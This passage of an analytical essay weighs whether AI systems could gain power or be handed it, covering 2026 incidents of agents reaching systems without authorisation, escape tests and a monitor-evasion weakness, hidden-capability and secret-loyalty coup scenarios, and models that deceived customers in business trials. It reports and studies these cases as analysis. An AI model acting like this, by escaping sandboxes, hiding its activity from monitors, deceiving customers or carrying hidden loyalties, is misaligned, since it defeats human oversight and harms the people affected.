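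The developers and several governments responded. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company linked the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused training again in September after another model gained limited internet access.

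The European Union's AI Office is investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI law covers what happened. An Australian inquiry also questioned OpenAI about its agents, and the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026).

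These responses are evidence that people can restrain AI developers, and that developers can restrain themselves. Pausing training is expensive for a company competing with rivals. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which invites complaints and lawsuits. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and nearly all of these measures came after agents had reached systems they were not supposed to access.

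In South Korea, people could intervene before Yoon achieved his aim because he had announced it on television and needed thousands of others to act. The AI agents announced nothing and didn't need soldiers or officials to obey them. They still needed their developers' computers, so OpenAI could stop them by pausing the work. OpenAI would have much less control over a copy running on someone else's computers.

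It is also unclear how hard the agents were trying to avoid a response. They don't appear to have been carrying out a long-term plan to escape human control. However, The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reports that agents that had reached Australian government websites removed traces of their activity, and that the outside security firm that found this could not tell whether they had done so deliberately. Known incidents are also a biased sample because they exclude any system that hid successfully, so a record of successful responses can't show how often people would catch a system that was trying to hide. It is even harder to judge from these cases whether a much more intelligent system could prevent people from responding at all.

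Tests that tell agents to escape give somewhat better evidence. When OpenAI ran such tests during the September pause, some agents got out of their restricted environments and reached the internet. The company found weaknesses it had to repair, but no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a more difficult route. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

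## Whether greater intelligence can gain the power it lacks

The AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 got access that nobody had given them, but no one has reported that they turned it into money, followers or authority. A more intelligent system might, and much of the dispute about superintelligence concerns how long such a system could keep using its power to gain more before it ran out of opportunities or somebody stopped it.

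### The case that it can

Humans are weaker than chimpanzees and slower than many of the animals they have hunted. Yet humans and their livestock now make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, and the survival of wild chimpanzees depends on human decisions. Humans gained this position through the spears, farms and guns they made, not because another species gave it to them. The blog post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls the comparison with superhuman AI "pretty compelling" before questioning it.

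Yudkowsky defends this view of intelligence in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website. He writes that people who hear the word "intelligence" often think of book-learning, or of a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. They say that success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". They also say that intelligence is no match for a gun, although intelligence produced the gun. If charm, bluffing and judging whom to trust are also work the brain does, a machine that was much better at thinking in general would be better at these too.

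Yudkowsky is right that social skill is cognitive, and *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* agrees that a good part of charm is social intelligence. But charm also depends on things outside the brain, since people laugh harder at a president's jokes than at the same jokes from a stranger. The post also notes that what makes an individual powerful today, in a world with markets and governments, differs from what made the species powerful.

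In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A system wouldn't need all six at the start, because it could use one to get another. A system good at hacking could steal computing time and use it for research. Bostrom also described a system that hides its abilities until it is too strong for anyone to stop.

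Skill can also make up for a lack of resources. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. He could give most people a rook and still beat them, and the weaker the opponent, the more pieces he could give away. But no player can win with only a king, so the analogy supports the argument only if an AI system starts with enough resources.

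People or software can also copy an AI, an advantage no human genius has had. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person for 168 hours a week instead of 40. Together they do the work of about 4 million people. These numbers are invented, but comparing one AI system with one head of state can mislead because one system can run as many copies. An article from the publisher O'Reilly dismisses apocalyptic fears as closer to science fiction but still raises concerns about AI's ability to act at such volume and speed. Unlike 4 million people, though, the copies are likely to share the same blind spots. They also need somebody to supply the computers they run on.

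### The case that it can't do so easily

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry less about intelligence and more about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but only modern humans have the knowledge and technology to change the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such technology, so they expect it to give its users more power. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they say that separating capability from power rebuts the idea that superintelligence would make human labour superfluous. They expect more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

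Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. Improving its own software wouldn't give it a bank account or an employer's permission. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

But a limit outside the AI system isn't necessarily secure. A system that was good enough at forging documents might pass a bank's identity check. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, so every improvement in the machine counts as an improvement in the person. It cites chess as a warning, because teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human had stopped adding anything. A person can still switch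 off a chess program that plays better than she does, but she can't check whether its moves are good. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* doubts that people will stay in control if executives leave most of their decisions to AI.

Patel accepts that a machine could have whatever skills and drives a politician has, but he still expects AI to gain power mainly through automated firms. In an earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he explains that such firms might do so well because they could copy their best manager thousands of times, with everything that manager knows, while a human firm has to recruit and train each new one. This is an argument against a sudden coup by one brilliant machine, but a large transfer of power could still happen, because a firm that takes every customer from its rivals becomes powerful even if it never deceives anyone.

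In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly objects to "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking, because the necessary data don't exist yet and cells grow at their own speed. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. His claim that AI's performance wasn't rising exponentially now looks wrong, but his argument about experiments doesn't depend on it.

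### Tasks with a low ceiling

In some tasks, extra intelligence may quickly stop helping. In a *chaotic* system, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger, in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), used a ball bouncing between round bumpers to show what this means for very intelligent machines. If each bounce multiplies the error by k, then

error after n bounces = kⁿ × starting error

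Suppose k is 5 and a camera measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre. After four bounces the error is 6 cm, more than twice the width of the ball. If a machine could measure the position to within the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, its predictions would still fail after about twelve bounces. Better reasoning wouldn't help, because it can't supply information that the measurement lacks.

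Weather is similar. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) estimated that cutting errors in the starting data to a tenth of their current level would extend useful daily forecasts by at most five days.

In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguished tasks limited by computation, such as chess, from tasks with intrinsic limits, such as writing, and tasks limited by knowledge, such as medical research. Fast computers help most with the first kind, but he thinks most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, because those teams already get nearly all they can from the data. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology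 doesn't set the limit, since better polls and software would help people as well as machines.

The early evidence doesn't settle this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute showing that language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and were about 20% behind the best human forecasters. If the trend continued, models would close that gap by mid-2027. But matching the best forecasters would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and only a clear lead over well-equipped human teams would refute it.

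Limits on prediction restrict power less than they appear to. Skilled pinball players trap the ball with a flipper, aim, and shoot again, so they never have to predict twelve bounces. Likewise, a government that can adjust its policy every month doesn't need a perfect ten-year forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient. They say that it couldn't calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but that people would be unable to tell whether its estimate was too high or too low.

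### What made humans dominant

Modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they were fairly rare. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance mainly to culture, which accumulates over generations, and much less to individual intelligence. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate it without preparing it correctly and died. The only survivor of their party lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

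A 2007 experiment led by the psychologist Esther Herrmann supports Henrich's view. Her team gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause. On social tests, such as learning a solution by watching others, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. Adult humans would easily beat chimpanzees on the tests of space, quantity and cause too, but by then they have spent years learning from other people.

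This weakens the claim that a more intelligent individual automatically dominates. Intelligence still matters, because learning from others is a cognitive ability and chimpanzees never developed a culture that could produce guns. The argument also offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a language model's training already includes a large share of what people have written down, and its copies can pass on what they learn much faster than human generations can. But written culture leaves out a lot of practical skill, as the novices in the laboratory trial discovered.

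People also have advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over early humans. They have the same accumulated knowledge as AI systems, they build those systems, and they can inspect or switch off most of them. Intelligence also hasn't given humans control of every species. Rats live in most cities, and mosquitoes still spread diseases that kill hundreds of thousands of people a year.

Some of the fastest conquests in history took place between groups of humans with no known difference in intelligence. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from such cases that a small force with modest advantages can defeat an empire. Cortés had steel and horses, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the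 Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. His conquest shows that a newcomer can gain power quickly by exploiting other people's quarrels, but not that superior intelligence is enough to do it.

### Nations and average intelligence

Patel suggests that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals, citing the economist Garett Jones. In *Hive Mind* (2015) and related papers, Jones argued that a person with one more IQ point earns about 1% more, while a country with an average one point higher produces about 6% more per person. At ten points, the difference would be about 10% in a person's wages but almost 80% in a country's output per person. Jones argued that this is because people with higher scores save more, cooperate more and make their colleagues more productive.

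The country averages behind the 6% figure are very unreliable. Many come from a collection that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had no test results for 104 of their 185 countries, so they estimated those scores from neighbouring countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. They also put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In a 2010 review, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues used more representative samples and estimated it at about 82.

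Jones also used international school tests, which have better samples. But schooling and nutrition raise test scores, and rich countries can afford more of both, so the correlation would exist even if intelligence had no effect on growth. The six-to-one ratio therefore deserves little weight.

The idea that the benefits of intelligence spread to other people doesn't depend on these data. Trevithick died poor, but others built on his engine. A commenter on Patel's essay took the idea further. They accepted that complicated social forces decide which individuals lead, but argued that communities with more "collective intelligence" generally get their way at the expense of others. If so, the important comparison is between a large population of cooperating AI systems and human institutions. Nobody knows how well the AI systems would cooperate.

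### Persuasion

A system that can change people's minds could in principle get anything those people control. The best evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

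The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Shifts are in points, compared with the control group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
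| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments clearly did better than the AI's average.

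The AI's lead seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false. So a fast writer with a lot of knowledge can beat the best human debaters at this task without understanding people any better than they do.

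In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The decision involved real money, but very little of it. The experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

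Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. If a system had one such conversation with a tenth of a country's voters, average opinion would have moved by about 0.2 points a few months later. That could matter in a very close referendum, but it is far from control of a government. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test them.

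Persuasion also needs an audience. These people were paid to take part, and their persuaders were strangers to them. A chatbot trying to persuade a president would first have to reach her, whereas her chief of staff already has her attention and trust. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for. The company, rather than the model, would then gain influence from the model's skill.

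### Money

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money overall. Later in the year, newer models with better tools ran the shop mostly at a profit. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar setup in their newsroom, they persuaded the model to give its stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

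Models do better when their customers are simulated. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, compared with roughly $5,500 for the best model three months earlier. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn over $60,000. Opus 4.6 made some money by promising refunds it didn't pay and fixing prices with competitors. Both tactics would be riskier with real customers, who could sue.

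These trials used small sums and models that developers have since improved, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of any permanent limit. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson still quoted Chollet's view that AI "cannot operate without supervision".

Even a very good trader can't take unlimited money from financial markets, though trading might look like a faster route because it doesn't require a shop or much charm. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when someone who knows a share is too cheap buys it, they push up the price until the opportunity is gone.

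The Medallion fund shows that intelligence can earn a great deal of money, but also that its gains have limits. The mathematician Jim Simons's firm runs the fund with scientists instead of traditional traders, and it reportedly made an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. At that rate, $1 million would have grown to about $4 trillion in 30 years. But the fund's methods work only with limited amounts of money, so the firm kept it to around $10 billion and paid out the profits. Its owners became billionaires and some became large political donors, but none of them led a country.

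A machine would also need somebody to accept it as a customer, supplier or account holder. It could use a human partner or a stolen identity, but the partner might keep the money, and a bank that discovered the theft could freeze the account.

### Invention

A technology that nobody else has could bring power without persuading anyone. Kelly's argument implies that it will usually arrive slowly, because thinking is only part of the work. A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much this matters:

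speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

Here f is the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of thinking and six of experiments and trials. If the thinking became a thousand times faster, the project would still take about six years, which is only 1.7 times faster.

The formula assumes the number of experiments stays the same. A better scientist might choose experiments so well that she needs half as many, which would cut the project to three years. She might also learn more from old data than Kelly allows. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, then predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. Those predictions were new knowledge from computation, but AlphaFold couldn't have made them without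 the earlier laboratory work.

Medicine is a good test of the delay. In 2019, Insilico Medicine began using AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib. It had a candidate drug within about 18 months, but results from a 71-patient trial didn't appear until June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. The results were promising, but six years after the work began, the drug still needed larger trials.

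The wait can be much shorter when powerful people want it to be. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December, although vaccines had often taken ten years. An attacker with a new pathogen wouldn't wait for regulators.

Some inventions can be used almost immediately. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google could use the discovery quickly because it owned the computers and could test the idea on records of past jobs. Mathematical proofs don't need clinical trials either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry as evidence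 that AI can do original work. Such a proof can be a great intellectual achievement without giving its discoverer power over anyone.

### Why AGI may be the wrong warning sign

Success in all three areas depends on how other agents react. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI fits the most dangerous systems poorly because it leaves out these reactions. The paper proposes a measure called *power-intelligence*, an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. A system that could gain influence in many different companies would score high, even if it were bad at geometry.

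On this account, high power-intelligence makes a system dangerous only if its relationships with other agents also give it a reason to harm them. *Defining dangerous AI* examines competition, dependence and complementarity, in which each side has something the other lacks. For example, an AI system that depends on technicians has a reason to protect them, but it might lose that reason once robots can do their work. Two equally able systems could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and one system could become more dangerous without becoming more able.

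This is more useful than an AGI score for judging whether a system might take power. But somebody has to choose the class of environments, and a system that is harmless in ordinary companies might do great damage in a military headquarters. The concept also fits systems that act for themselves better than tools that help a person do harm.

### Where the sides disagree

Few people on either side believe that intelligence is useless, or that it works without any resources. They disagree mainly about how quickly a system could turn a little power into a lot, how far it could go, and whether people would notice in time. Suppose a system starts with $1,000 and reinvests everything it earns. It needs 20 doublings to reach a billion dollars:

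| What changes | One assumption | Another assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling | One month: 20 months in all | One year: 20 years in all |
| When opportunities run out | After 20 doublings: about $1 billion | After 10 doublings: about $1 million |
| Chance per doubling that somebody notices and stops it | 1%: 82% chance of reaching $1 billion | 10%: 12% chance of reaching $1 billion |

Yudkowsky and Bostrom would expect an outcome closer to the first column, at least for a system far more intelligent than people. Such a system could work much faster than people, invent options they hadn't considered, and recognise which of its actions would look suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect an outcome closer to the second column, because institutions change slowly, many tasks leave little room for improvement, and every new deployment gives people another chance to intervene.

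In reality, the chance of discovery would change from step to step. A larger operation is harder to hide, and coalitions against rising powers usually form only once the danger is visible. But a more powerful system may be harder to stop after somebody notices it. Longer trials of AI-run businesses, studies of repeated attempts to persuade the same people, and tests in which agents try to hide from monitors would make these guesses less arbitrary.

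Patel's automated firms could grow openly. They would publish accounts, pay taxes and sell things people wanted. People who noticed their growth would resist it only if they saw a reason to object, and most of the firms' customers, at least at first, wouldn't have one.

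## Power that people hand to AI systems

Customers give an automated firm a little power with every purchase. Governments and employers hand over far more when they act on a computer's output without checking it, and the effects can be large even if the computer isn't very intelligent.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and from 2015 the government used software to look for those who had reported too little. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, went on benefits and truthfully reported no income for the second half. The software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and therefore owed money. Staff had once checked such mismatches with employers, but now she had to prove the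 debt wrong herself. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Dividing by 26 takes almost no intelligence, but it did so much harm because a department with legal powers treated the result as a debt.

### When software has power over people

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Some affect people's interests directly, as Robodebt did. Others change people's options, for example by making it impossible to copy a film. Still others influence what people believe and want by choosing which posts they see. Lazar thinks it matters little whether a system counts as AI, since much simpler software can raise the same problems.

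It is harder to say whether the software or its owner holds the power. Lazar suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have acted otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. By this test, Robodebt's software had no power of its own, because it followed a rule that officials had chosen and could change. A system might have power of its own if it learned its own rules and worked too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control.

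Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. The case is less clear than he suggests, because the companies that run these chatbots can retrain or withdraw them. One of his examples is a chatbot refusing a request. The chatbot is usually applying the company's policy when it refuses, so the refusal is better evidence of the company's power than of the chatbot's.

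He measures power over people by its degree (how much A can do to B), its scope (how much of B's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people A has power over). A system can have little power over each person but a lot over all of them together. If 10 million people vote and a chatbot moves 0.5% of them from one party to the other, it turns a tie into a lead of 100,000 votes.

### Albania's AI minister

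In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would join his cabinet. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, which Rama promised would become "100% free of corruption". Until then, Diella had answered questions on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The state's information agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

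Diella got a title but no clear authority. The president's decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). An analyst quoted in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* said that the officials who sign off on a tender make the final decision. A year after the announcement, Diella had no staff or budget, its role in tenders was unclear, and the project was still in development, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

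Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees, and in October 2026 it refused. It found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports that the court called Diella an AI platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, which stays with the official who holds it by law. Two dissenting judges would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

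People around the world have called Diella a minister, but the title alone gives it little power because Albanian law doesn't require anyone to treat its decisions as binding. There is no good evidence that it has decided a single tender. Robodebt's software put hundreds of thousands of people into debt without having any title.

Even if Diella did award tenders, the people who control its software and the documents it reads could still influence the result. Prosecutors suspect leaders of the agency that built it of rigging tenders. 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026) reports that Diella's own development is not among those tenders and that no court has convicted anyone. Rama planned to take decisions away from officials whom bidders could bribe, but this might have given bidders a reason to bribe different officials.

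### How advice turns into dependence

Institutions usually hand over power more gradually than Rama proposed to. Suppose the president's agriculture ministry buys a model that forecasts harvests and recommends how much grain to store. At first the ministry's analysts make their own forecasts and treat the model's as advice, so the model affects how much grain is stored only when they find its advice convincing.

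The model is usually right and the analysts are busy, so they begin to accept its recommendations by default. Doing so also protects them, because an analyst who wrongly overrules the model has to explain herself, while one who follows it can blame the software. Experts can defer to a computer even when they have the evidence in front of them. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group got 82% right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

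The ministry then decides that it doesn't need so many analysts, and those who stay get less practice. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of lost skill among experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths, the doctors found at least one in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found at least one in 22%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but a loss of skill is a plausible explanation.

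Some managers cut staff before any AI system can replace them. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe a conversation one of them had with someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the American government. Asked whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security, this person said it was a non-issue, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

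If the ministry dismisses the analysts who check the model's recommendations, more mistakes can get through even when the model improves. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 are wrong. If the analysts catch 15 of these, 5 mistakes get through. A new version makes only 10 mistakes, so the ministry dismisses the analysts, and all 10 get through. That is twice as many as before, though the ministry may still think the savings are worth it.

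By this stage the ministry depends on the model. If the forecasts start to look strange a month before the harvest, nobody there can make better ones in time. The Albanian court said officials must be able to suspend an AI system if someone may have tampered with it, but suspending it helps only if people can do its work in the meantime. Most of the power the ministry has lost may go to the model's supplier, which can raise the price or change how the model works.

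Depending on a machine isn't always a problem. Banks no longer employ clerks who can add up a ledger by hand, and they don't need to, because another computer can check the sum. A harvest forecast is harder to check. The ministry could keep a few analysts who work without the model, or buy a second model from another supplier, but both cost money every year and seem unnecessary until something goes wrong.

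### AI among markets and bureaucracies

People handed decisions to impersonal systems long before they had computers. Farrell and Shalizi class AI with markets and bureaucracies as *social technologies*, meaning systematic ways of organising relationships among people. All of them make a complicated world manageable by simplifying it. A price reduces everything about a product to one number, and a census puts each person in a few categories. A language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into something people can ask questions of. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had argued earlier, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), that such models are mainly a way to use information that other people have accumulated.

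Farrell and Shalizi recommend asking what information any such system leaves out and who gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, learned to mix poor grain with just enough good grain to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against rules that looked technical. Robodebt's fortnightly average likewise left out when people had earned their money, the information that would have cleared them.

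This view explains why a simple system can have so much power, because its effects depend on the institution that adopts its summaries. Farrell and Shalizi also think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That claim is harder to accept after AI agents broke into outside systems without permission in 2026. Their account of institutions doesn't depend on that claim, because a bureaucracy can misuse a forecast whether or not the software that made it has goals.

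### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their whole society through many separate decisions like the ministry's. People influence the economy, the state and culture by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Some governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could put every government in that position.

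Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any AI system planning a takeover. A firm replaces its workers because its rivals are doing so, and a government that refuses to automate falls behind its neighbours. Changes in one area then make it harder to resist changes in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that let them automate more. People might still vote and shop, but their votes and purchases would affect less and less. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent, and could end in disaster if these systems no longer had any reason to provide what people need to live.

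People might keep their influence without working if they still owned the machines. Pensioners have a lot of influence in most democracies even though they no longer work, but the judges and officials who enforce their rights expect to grow old themselves. Ownership is also much less equal than voting, so it would protect some people far better than others.

Another reply is that well-designed AI would help people notice the danger and organise against it. This would make an accidental loss of control less likely, but it wouldn't remove the competition. A manager whose AI adviser warns her about the long-term effects of automation may still automate because her firm would otherwise go bankrupt. Governments can sometimes solve this kind of problem together. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although those chemicals were much easier to replace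 than AI might be.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise that AI will replace nearly everyone, because they expect many people to work on controlling it. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and the argument is much weaker.

History also suggests that being needed isn't enough to give people influence. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved people and treated them appallingly. Workers gain influence when they can refuse to work and nobody can force them, so the ability to refuse matters at least as much as the demand for their labour.

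### Rulers who no longer need people to obey

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to obey, as some South Korean soldiers effectively did in 2024. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this limit on power. If machines did these people's jobs and obeyed one person, a coup would need hardly any supporters, and strikes afterwards would achieve little.

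Suppose a ruler's illegal order has to pass through ten people, each of whom has an 80% chance of obeying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the ruler replaces eight of them with machines that always obey, the chance that the order gets through rises to 64%, even though she is no more intelligent or persuasive than before and has no new legal authority.

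The change also affects what happens when she leaves office. Officials would start obeying her successor. Machines would do the same if they were built to obey the office, but they would keep obeying her if they were built to obey her personally. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country fails to settle this in time. During a crisis, its army hurries to replace soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

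The ordinary woman of equal ability could also benefit if she ran a leading AI company. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces her staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to her. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army buys a system that is loyal to her. Researchers have built models that hide a behaviour until a certain signal appears, although that is far simpler than hiding a plan for a coup. Forethought also warns that a few insiders might have exclusive access to the best systems for hacking, planning or designing weapons.

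Forethought acknowledges that all this requires far more advanced AI than today's, and that armies will be cautious and under pressure to buy systems that follow the law. A fully automated army looks distant because useful robots are scarce, but a ruler wouldn't need to replace everyone. Automated surveillance could help her find opponents long before robots could guard a parliament. Forethought also notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

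The ruler would still depend on the people who maintained and powered the machines, but she would depend on fewer people and could watch them more closely. The engineers who maintained the army's software might even become more powerful than generals are now.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI would carry out a ruler's wishes as faithfully as this argument assumes. Besides passing down orders, officials have to balance conflicting goals, such as supplying an army and feeding civilians, and no algorithm can show how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Local officials could also learn to write reports that mislead the AI, just as they now mislead their superiors. AI may not be good at predicting revolts either, since people in a repressive state hide their opinions and leave little data to learn from.

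These are good reasons to expect an automated dictatorship to govern badly, but weaker reasons to expect a coup to fail, because keeping lawmakers out of a building is much simpler than running an economy. Dictators have also stayed in power for decades while governing badly.

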